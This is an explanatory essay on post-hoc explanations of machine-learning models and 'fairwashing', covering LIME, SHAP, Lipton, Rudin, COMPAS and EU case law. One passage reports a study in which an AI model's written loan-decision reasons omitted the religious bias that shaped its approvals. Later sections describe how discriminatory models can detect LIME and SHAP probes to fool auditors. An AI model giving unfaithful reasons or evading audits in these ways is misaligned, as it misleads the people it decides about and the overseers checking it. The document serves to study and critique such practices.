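# Post-hoc explanations as rationalization and "fairwashing": the case made by machine-learning researchers

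## What is a post-hoc explanation, and why did Lipton warn that it could mislead?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced after the model is built and without changing it. Lenders use machine-learning models to score credit applications and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and the people affected often want a reason. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to read a reason directly from them, so researchers have devised general methods for producing reasons afterwards. Two of the best known are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton warned that such explanations could be plausible but wrong, and from 2019 other researchers showed by experiment that a discriminatory model can be given an innocent-looking explanation.

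Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. If the bank used an interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough that people can follow how it reaches its output, the applicant could check the decision herself. She could see how many points she gained for income, how many she lost for debt, and that her total fell below the pass mark. If the bank instead used a black box, a model whose workings people cannot see because it is too complex to follow or its owner keeps it secret, the bank can still give her something that looks like the points table. It trains a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box's decisions and offers her the surrogate as the explanation.

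The usual measure of how well the imitation succeeds is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the black box. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, write it as

$$\text{fidelity}(c)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{I}\big(c(x)=b(x)\big)$$

where $b$ is the black box, $c$ is the surrogate, and $\mathbb{I}$ counts 1 for each person on whom the two models agree and 0 for each on whom they differ. $X$ is what they call the suing group: the people who challenge their decisions and to whom the bank owes an explanation.

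Fidelity concerns only whether a surrogate's outputs match the model's. Faithfulness is a stronger requirement, since a faithful explanation must reflect what the model computes. Suppose the people in the suing group with low incomes are exactly those who live in one postal district. A black box that uses only the district and a surrogate that uses only income can then agree on every applicant in the group. The surrogate has perfect fidelity, but the explanation "your income was too low" is false because the black box did not use income. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argue that conflating the two is dangerous.

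Where the worry is discrimination, one more quantity matters. The parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\big|P(\hat{y}=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat{y}=1\mid s=0)\big|$$

Here $\hat{y}=1$ means an approval and $s$ marks the group. If the bank approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Aïvodji and colleagues call this gap unfairness, measured by demographic parity. "Unfairness" is a strong word for it, since a gap can have causes other than discrimination, and there are rival measures, including a common one that compares the groups' error rates. But anyone can compute the gap for both a black box and its surrogate, and the definition of fidelity does not require the two gaps to be equal.

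### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP build a surrogate for one decision at a time rather than for the whole black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based on the idea that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case.

For the refused applicant the procedure runs roughly like this. Make several thousand altered copies of her application, with the income a little higher here and the debt a little lower there. Run every copy through the black box and note the output. Then fit a linear model, which is just a weighted sum of features, to those results, counting the copies close to the original more heavily than the distant ones and keeping the number of features small enough to read. The weights are the explanation: debt pushed strongly towards refusal, income slightly towards approval. In symbols,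 LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(b(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $z$ runs over the altered copies, $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as a copy gets further from the original case $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. None of this requires a look inside the black box, so the method works on secret models as well as on complicated ones.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods share a form. Each gives every feature a score, and the scores add up, at least approximately, to the model's output. They chose the scores using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model's average output is a 50% chance of approval, and we reveal an applicant's features one by one. Her income lowers the figure to 40%, and her debt then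 lowers it to 10%. In the other order, debt lowers it from 50% to 30%, and income from 30% to 10%. Income lowered the figure by 10 points in one order and 20 in the other, so its score is the average, −15. Debt lowered it by 30 and 20, so its score is −25, and the two scores add up to exactly the 40-point drop.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the scores sum to the model's output for that case, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing Shapley values exactly is hard, so SHAP fills in the "unrevealed" features with values from other cases, commonly assuming that features vary independently. Some of the resulting copies describe implausible applicants. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) write in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that the two methods solve the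 same fitting problem and differ mainly in how they set the weights and the penalty, with LIME using rules of thumb and SHAP using game theory.

The inventors of both methods acknowledged that they were simplifying. Lundberg and Lee wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", but that a complex model needs a simpler stand-in. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. For example, if an image model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of important patches can explain why, because the whole image is sepia. They suggested estimating how well the stand-in fits the model and showing users that estimate. They also tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew, each of which used at most ten features for any one case. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that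 mattered.

### Lipton on the word "interpretable"

Lipton (2016) began *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper that he revised for a journal in 2018, by objecting that researchers often claimed their models were interpretable as though this were self-evident, and that few of them defined the term. He concluded that it has no single meaning.

Lipton argues that people ask for an interpretation when the score researchers use to judge a model leaves out something they care about. A hiring model, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write ethics into the function that training optimises. Lipton also cites a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital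 that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them, and nobody could have seen the problem from the model's accuracy.

Lipton groups some meanings of interpretability under transparency, which concerns how the model works. In the strictest sense, which Lipton calls simulatability, a model is transparent if a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and step make sense on its own, as when a branch in a decision tree corresponds to "blood pressure above 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they cannot prove this for modern deep networks.

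Unlike transparency, post-hoc interpretation need not reveal how a model works. It includes text explanations, heat maps laid over images, lists of similar past cases and local surrogates such as LIME's. The reasons people give may not reveal how they decided either. Lipton observes that people have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that they may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. Anyone who calls a human loan officer interpretable because she can give reasons is using the word in its post-hoc sense.

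### The warning

Lipton also drew his warning from the comparison with people. He cautioned against blindly embracing post-hoc interpretations, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands". Someone who optimizes a method this way might, "deliberately or not", produce explanations that are misleading but plausible. His example was admissions, where selectors credit successful applicants with virtues such as leadership or originality. He wrote that these attributions often disguise racial or gender discrimination, citing a 2014 newspaper article about Harvard and Asian-American applicants.

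The words "or not" mean that explanations can mislead without anyone lying. The bank might, for example, try several explanation methods on its customers and keep whichever one draws the fewest complaints. Customers can be satisfied with a reason that wasn't the actual basis for the decision, so the bank could drift towards false explanations in good faith.

Lipton had already found this weakness in a method for generating text explanations. Samantha Krening and colleagues had proposed a system in which one model chose actions and a separate model put reasons for them into words. The second model learned from explanations that human players had given, so it was trained to produce what a person would probably say. Lipton noted that its explanations might not faithfully describe the decisions, however plausible they looked. Jacovi and Goldberg later made the same point about explanation generators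 that learn from human-written reasons, and added that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

New European regulations proposed a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". He argued that an explanation would help someone contest a decision only if it rested on falsifiable claims and offered a way to get the decision changed if those claims proved false. "Your debt is too high for your income" could meet this standard if the applicant can reapply with less debt and see whether the decision changes, but "Your overall profile was not strong enough" is too vague to test.

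The 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* omits that question but is blunter elsewhere. Lipton writes that the literature on text explanations has "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer. He also asks who can say which LIME settings are correct when nobody has rigorously defined the objective.

Lipton's warning rested on argument and analogy. He reported no experiment and no case of a company misleading anyone with a post-hoc explanation, and his admissions example concerns people. The stronger part of his case is that there is no standard for judging whether a post-hoc explanation is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues' check on known models partly addresses this, but such a check is possible only when somebody already knows the right answer.

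Lipton also granted that post-hoc explanations can be informative. A diagnostic model that points to similar cases may help a doctor even if its workings stay obscure, and this doesn't require giving up accuracy. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues supports this view. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When 27 graduate students saw ten of its outputs, 10 of them trusted it and 12 suspected that snow played a part. After they had also seen LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test was small and nobody was trying to hide the flaw, but the explanations plainly helped the students notice it.

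Lipton also denied that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of features involves too many calculations for a person to work through, and its weights can be misleading. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, and these inputs mean little to a reader. He warned against giving up predictive power too readily, since using a transparent model to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving care. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, disputes that transparent models are usually less accurate.

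Language models now often give a written justification with a decision, and researchers have begun to measure how closely the two match. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, decide 2,500 loan applications in paired versions that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. It approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it rejected one version because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed its concern about the same ratio. More encouragingly, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found across 18 models that stated reasons helped observers predict a model's behaviour on similar cases, although 5–15% of the explanations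 led every observer to the wrong prediction. Any single faithfulness rate should be treated with caution, because it depends on how faithfulness is measured. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning with three different classifiers and got rates from 69.7% to 82.6%.

### Error, selection and deception

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded from the start that a surrogate unintentionally gets some cases wrong, as a straight line does when fitted to a curve. Reporting the quality of the fit is a reasonable remedy for this kind of error.

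Selective choice is harder to catch, because many surrogates can fit a black box about equally well and someone has to pick one. For the bank with a parity gap of 0.2 among its 1,000 applicants, a surrogate might refuse 50 of the men the bank approved, approve 50 of the women it refused, and agree with the black box on everyone else. The surrogate approves 250 men and 250 women, so its parity gap is zero, and its fidelity is 90%. Aïvodji and colleagues use the word rationalization for finding an explanation that fits the decisions but makes them look fairer than they are. A person could do this innocently, by trying several settings and keeping the result that reads best.

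Fairwashing means promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. A company does this when it deliberately chooses a flattering surrogate to show an auditor so that its model seems fair. It can also tamper with the black box itself. Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that detect the altered copies of inputs LIME and SHAP rely on and give innocuous outputs for them. Even an auditor who runs the explanation method herself then gets a false result.

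## Must an explanation of a black box be wrong, as Rudin argues?

Even someone who explains a black box in good faith will get it wrong somewhere, according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2019. By an explanation she means a surrogate, and her argument runs:

1. A surrogate completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box.
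2. Nobody would then need the black box, because people could use the surrogate instead and follow how it works.
3. So a surrogate for a model that people really cannot follow must misrepresent it for some inputs.

If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a bank with 1,000 applicants will get 100 wrong explanations. Rudin argues that if the bank can't tell which ones are wrong, it can't trust any of them, and so it can't trust the black box either.

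Rudin's own wording, "Explanations must be wrong," claims more than her argument supports. A model that is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret may be quite simple, in which case the owner could explain it perfectly by publishing it. The 100 wrong explanations are also easier to find than she suggests. The bank can run both models on every applicant and list the cases where they differ, and a refused applicant would notice if her explanation implied an approval. Wrong explanations are harder to find among the other 900 cases, where the models' outputs match but the reasons for them may differ.

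### The same outputs from a different calculation

Rudin considers this gap between fidelity and faithfulness the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate who will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

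A linear explanation of a score can show a race effect even when the score ignores race. In an invented example, a score gives 10 points to every 20-year-old and 2 points to everyone aged 40 or 60, regardless of race. Of four black defendants, two are 20, one is 40 and one is 60. Of four white defendants, one is 20, two are 40 and one is 60. A linear model of age and race, fitted to the eight scores by least squares, subtracts about 4.2 points for every 20 years of age and adds about 0.95 points for being black. A straight line can't follow the sharp drop between 20 and 40, and since the black defendants are younger on average, the race term picks up part of what the line misses.

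ProPublica's surrogate may have unintentionally made COMPAS look more discriminatory than it is, which is the reverse of fairwashing. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself.

Even if Rudin's objection to the surrogate is right, COMPAS could still be unfair. If black defendants are younger or have longer criminal records, a score built from age and criminal record will rate them as riskier on average, and the parity gap will be real whether or not race is an input. ProPublica also compared error rates for black and white defendants, and Rudin's objection doesn't apply to that comparison.

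Rudin's own account of COMPAS is tentative, too. It draws on *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, in which Rudin, Wang and Coker try to work out from public data how the secret score is calculated. They are also inferring how a model works without seeing inside it, so they could make the kind of error she describes. She writes only that it is "entirely possible" that COMPAS ignores race, and adds that it doesn't seem to depend heavily on past criminal history.

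Rudin proposes to clear up the confusion by changing the vocabulary. A surrogate's output such as "predicted to be arrested because she is black" describes a pattern in the predictions, and Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable. If interpretable models were much less accurate, a court or a bank might reasonably put up with imperfect explanations of a better model. Rudin reproduces a graph from a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. She points out that the graph isn't based on data and its axes have no units.

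Her best-known counterexample is a rival to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\big(f \text{ misclassifies case } i\big)+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where the size is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the algorithm keeps a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this complete model:

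- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. She considers the number of factors a danger in itself, because if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error (73%, if the 130 entries are independent). But equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, called a similar figure of 137 inputs false in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the items assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. With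 ten inputs, the chance of at least one mistyped entry would be under 10%.

One county is limited evidence for a general claim, and the Broward data have problems. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important fault in the files ProPublica assembled to study reoffending within two years. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, warn against using such datasets as simple performance benchmarks without regard to the complexities of criminal justice. But Rudin also cites other work in which standard and interpretable methods predicted recidivism about equally well across many crime types and definitions. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest whose entrants had to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in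 performance between the two kinds of model on FICO's data.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin offers a theory of why this happens. It starts with noise. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict either with certainty. A complicated model fitted to noisy data tends to learn accidents of the sample and do worse on new cases. The analyst therefore has to use simpler models, and many of them turn out to be about equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that where many good models exist, some are probably simple enough for people to understand. The argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones.

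Both conditions limit the claim, which covers data in tables with features that mean something to a person, such as age, income or number of arrests. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where she says labels are not noisy because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. For images, she points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. In August 2026, she had nothing similar to offer for language. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she said that "we currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them.

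That same month, the company Guide Labs described an attempt to build an interpretable language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). They labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts and put a layer for those concepts between the main network and its output. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. Their model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that the constraint reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as models grew, which is good evidence against the idea that interpretability must reduce performance more in larger models. But the exact sum covers only the last step. The network that decides which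 concepts are present is still a transformer, the same kind of large neural network that other language models use, and nobody can read its calculation directly the way they can read a three-rule list.

### Can a partial explanation be enough?

One of Rudin's own examples weakens the first step of her argument, because it shows that an explanation of one decision can be faithful without equalling the model. A lender's model might contain hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. A refused applicant needs to see only the condition she met, for example that she had at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. That explanation is entirely true, though it leaves out nearly all of the model. Rudin presents such explanations as an advantage of certain interpretable models, and a neural network may contain no such condition to show. Her claim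 that explanations "must be wrong" holds for surrogates that stand in for a whole complex model, but not for every statement about the model.

Rudin also objects that partial explanations often leave out too much. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network relied on, but not what it did with them. She prints two for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. In SPIE's interview *Beyond the black box*, she combines the two objections, saying that post-hoc explanations are generally unfaithful, "or they are so incomplete that they become useless anyway". The objection about incompleteness is easier to defend than the claim that explanations must be wrong, but experiments would have to show whether incomplete explanations are useless.

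Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote Rudin's argument and accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning. But they observe that people rely on the explanations of human experts, which, as Lipton noted, can have the same weakness. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with a black box identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also had heat maps. The radiologists became more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found no benefit or even harm, and defend explanations as one tool among several.

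Rudin concedes in passing that post-hoc explanations can reveal some faults in a model. She describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine, and writes that even post-hoc explanations would have exposed this.

In each of these successes, the user can check the explanation against another source. A radiologist can look at the x-ray herself and judge whether the highlighted patch deserves attention, so a rough pointer helps her even if it misdescribes the network. A borrower who wants to know why the bank's model turned her down has only the explanation to go on, and if it is wrong, she may spend a year paying off a debt that didn't affect the decision. Hatherley and colleagues have a good case for doctors, but it doesn't apply to people who need an explanation to contest a decision.

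Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, explicitly draws a similar boundary, defending post-hoc explanations only for open models used in science. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models that they know to be false in detail, and Oh argues that approximate explanations can teach them about the world in the same way, provided they test the resulting hypotheses. For example, a biologist may get a good idea about a disease from an imperfect explanation of a neural network, then test it in the laboratory. Oh excludes proprietary systems, so the defence does not cover COMPAS or a bank's secret score.

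Theoretical work has meanwhile produced a different objection, which applies even when an explanation contains no error. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation of one decision tells its recipient about the model. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models the bank might be using, given what the applicant knows already. Once she learns the output $b(x)$ for her own case $x$, and then the explanation $E(b,x)$, two smaller sets remain:

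$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x)=b(x)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x)=E(b,x)\}$$

They call the explanation informative if the second set has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than the first. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels, so a lower value means the explanation has narrowed down how the model might behave.

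They then prove that several popular methods fail this test when $\mathcal{F}$ is broad. One of them gives the slope of the model at the applicant's case, meaning how fast the output changes with each feature. Any smooth model can be altered in a tiny region around her case to have that slope there, without changing its outputs for the other applicants. Knowing the slope therefore gives no information about how the model treats anyone else. SHAP scores are similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, as are what-if explanations ("with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified") about smooth functions in general.

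The slope in this proof is exactly right, so the result supports Rudin's complaint that explanations can leave out too much to be useful, but not her claim that they must be wrong. The proofs also show that SHAP becomes informative if the applicant knows that the tree is shallow, and that slopes become informative if she knows that the model changes gradually. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties, or guarantee that an explanation holds for all cases close to the applicant's.

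Their test is severe because it covers what an explanation guarantees about any model in the set, including very erratic ones. Models in use may be less erratic, which would explain why Wang and Yin's participants learned to predict one. But applicants who must rely on the lender for all their information can't assume that the lender's model is less erratic.

### Rudin's proposals and European law

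Rudin doubts that companies will give up black boxes voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for a three-rule list that anyone can copy. She suggests two possible laws. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She warns that the stronger rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from useful work.

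Both proposals depend on someone searching hard for an interpretable model, which can be computationally difficult. Under the weaker rule, the organisation that wants to use the black box does the searching, and a half-hearted search would make the black box look necessary. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but outsiders would need the data to support their criticism.

Rudin noted that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required only an explanation, not an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be "accurate, complete, or faithful to the underlying model". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since answered much of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

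A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The explanation contradicted the decision. The Vienna court hearing her case asked whether the GDPR entitled her to enough information to check that the decision was really based on what the company told her. The court reasoned that without such a right, any company could supply false information.

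The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" largely settles Rudin's question as far as accuracy and faithfulness are concerned. A bank whose model uses postal districts would not comply by describing a surrogate that uses income, however closely the outputs matched. The Court also held that a model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the result that counted against CK. But the explanation need not be complete. The company does not have to disclose its full algorithm, and handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because CK could not understand it.

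The judgment gives less guidance on how to prove that an explanation is accurate. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice answered the question about checking together with two others and never expressly said that she must be able to verify the explanation herself. If a company pleads trade secrets, it must show the protected information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The regulator or court could compare the explanation with the model, but the judgment sets no test for how closely the two must agree.

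The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might accept a what-if explanation, telling CK how far different data would have changed the result. A company can check such a statement by running the model, so it can easily be true. But Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that it is an inefficient way to detect mistakes in the data or the computation, which are among the best grounds for having a decision revoked. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. CK could then have tested whether her address or her age made the difference, instead of accepting the one comparison the company picked.

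Newer EU laws add duties to explain. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, notes that the AI Act's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. For consumer loans, a 2023 directive entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of any automated processing. Górski fears that technical explanations will turn these rights into a "regulatory fiction", with companies complying formally while borrowers learn nothing they can use, and argues that lenders should also owe a legal justification. That would give borrowers reasons they could dispute, but a lender can offer a sound justification even if its model refused the loan on different grounds.

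## How can an unfair model be given a fair-looking explanation?

A lender that wanted to hide discrimination could choose a fair-looking surrogate from the many that imitate its black-box model about equally well. Or it could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the altered copies of their data that LIME and SHAP use to produce explanations.

### How much can a few errors hide?

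Suppose a black box approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a parity gap of 20 points. A surrogate approves 45 of those 50 men, the same 30 women, and 8 more women. The two models disagree about 13 of the 200 people, so the surrogate's fidelity is high, at 93.5%. But it approves 45% of the men and 38% of the women, a gap of only 7 points.

The surrogate manages this because all 13 errors push the same way, either against men or in favour of women. With 100 people in each group, every error moves one group's approval rate by one point. More generally, take $N$ people in two equal groups and a surrogate that disagrees with the black box on a share $d$ of them. It makes $dN$ errors, and each moves one group's rate by $2/N$, so the gap can shrink by at most

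$$dN\times\frac{2}{N}=2d$$

Here $d$ is 6.5%, and the gap shrinks by the full 13 points. Removing the 20-point gap would require disagreement on 10% of cases.

A surrogate can hide the gap with less loss of fidelity when the groups differ in size. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the black box approves each group at the same rate as before. A surrogate that approves 20 more women than the black box does has no gap in approval rates, and its fidelity is 98%.

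Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the general rule behind this arithmetic in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. If each person is scored +1 when the surrogate approves them but the black box refuses them, −1 in the reverse case and 0 when the two agree, the surrogate's gap differs from the black box's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average scores. In the example, the average is −0.05 for men and +0.08 for women, which accounts for the 13 points. Errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out, so a surrogate with many errors can still reproduce the gap correctly. Fidelity limits how much of a gap a surrogate can hide, but doesn't show whether it hides any.

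A surrogate can misstate the gap unintentionally. Balagopalan and colleagues tested four common explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Such errors can make a model look fairer or less fair, depending on their direction.

### Searching for a flattering surrogate

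In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search with a program they called LaundryML. They adapted CORELS, the algorithm that produced Rudin's three-rule rival to COMPAS, so that it looks for the rule list $c$ that minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,\big(1-\text{fidelity}(c)\big)+\beta\,\text{gap}(c)+\lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is again the price of each. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the search cares about looking fair, and at $\beta=0$ it simply looks for a short and accurate imitation. For the 200 applicants above, a perfect imitation scores $0.2\beta$ and the flattering surrogate scores $0.065(1-\beta)+0.07\beta$, if the two lists are equally long. The flattering one wins once $\beta$ exceeds one third. The program returns many good lists rather than a single winner, so a company can look through them and choose.

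Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. Adult Income holds records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. ProPublica Recidivism holds records of 6,167 Florida defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Of the rule lists that at least halved the black box's gap, these had the highest fidelity:

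| Data | Groups compared by | Black box's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica Recidivism | race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

They also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. On Adult Income, sex ranked second in the black box and last in the surrogate. On ProPublica Recidivism, race dropped from fifth to thirteenth.

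The Adult Income result is the more worrying of the two, because the ProPublica surrogate misdescribes a quarter of the decisions, and many of those defendants would notice that their explanation contradicted the black box's prediction. But the Adult surrogate's fidelity of 0.908 is less impressive than it looks. Most people in the Adult data earn less than $50,000, and a crude surrogate can score well when one outcome is common. If a bank approves only 10% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone has a fidelity of 90% and a gap of zero.

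The same objection applies more strongly to the researchers' explanations of single decisions. They selected the 2,634 women in the Adult data whom the black box had put in the low-income class and for whom the gap among similar people was above 5 points. In the ProPublica data, 285 black defendants met the equivalent conditions. With $\beta$ at 0.9, the program found an explanation for each woman that gave her the right output and had a gap of zero among the people most similar to her. For each defendant, it found one with at most half the black box's gap.

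But an individual explanation counted as a match if it gave the same output as the model for that one person. A rule that predicts a low income for everyone in the neighbourhood passes this test, and its gap is zero because it treats everyone the same. So finding 2,634 such explanations was not technically difficult. The result still matters to people who challenge a decision, because someone who sees only her own explanation can't easily apply a stricter test.

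### New people and new models

The surrogates from 2019 fitted people outside the suing group slightly less well, which suggested that a company might get caught if more people joined the complaint. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this on a larger scale in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. Their datasets were Adult Income, COMPAS, Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) and Default Credit (Taiwanese credit-card holders). They also tried four kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness, some of which compare error rates instead of approval rates. This time they limited how unfair the surrogate could be and looked for the highest fidelity within that limit.

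Surrogates using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, could be built with at most half the original model's unfairness in every reported combination. Their fidelity to the model stayed above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Default Credit. Surrogates built with no limit on unfairness fitted only a little better, so an auditor could not have identified the fair-looking ones by a poor fit.

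The Default Credit figure means little, because the black boxes for that dataset had parity gaps of only 2 or 3 points, so a company would have had almost nothing to hide. COMPAS is a harder test because its black boxes had parity gaps of 24 to 28 points. The fair-looking surrogates for COMPAS had lower fidelity than those for the other three datasets.

The surrogates kept a similar balance of fidelity and fairness on people who were not in the data used to build them. A bank could therefore prepare one fair-looking explanation and reuse it for later complaints. In many cases, though not all, it could also keep the explanation after replacing its model. One surrogate, built to make a neural network look fair on the Adult Income dataset, had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. This is not very surprising, since models that learn the same task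 from the same data tend to make the same predictions for most people.

A black box is harder to fairwash when the surrogates that fit it well all have about the same parity gap as it does, because none of them makes it look much fairer. Aïvodji and colleagues computed the range of parity gaps that logistic regressions could have at a given level of fidelity. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income.

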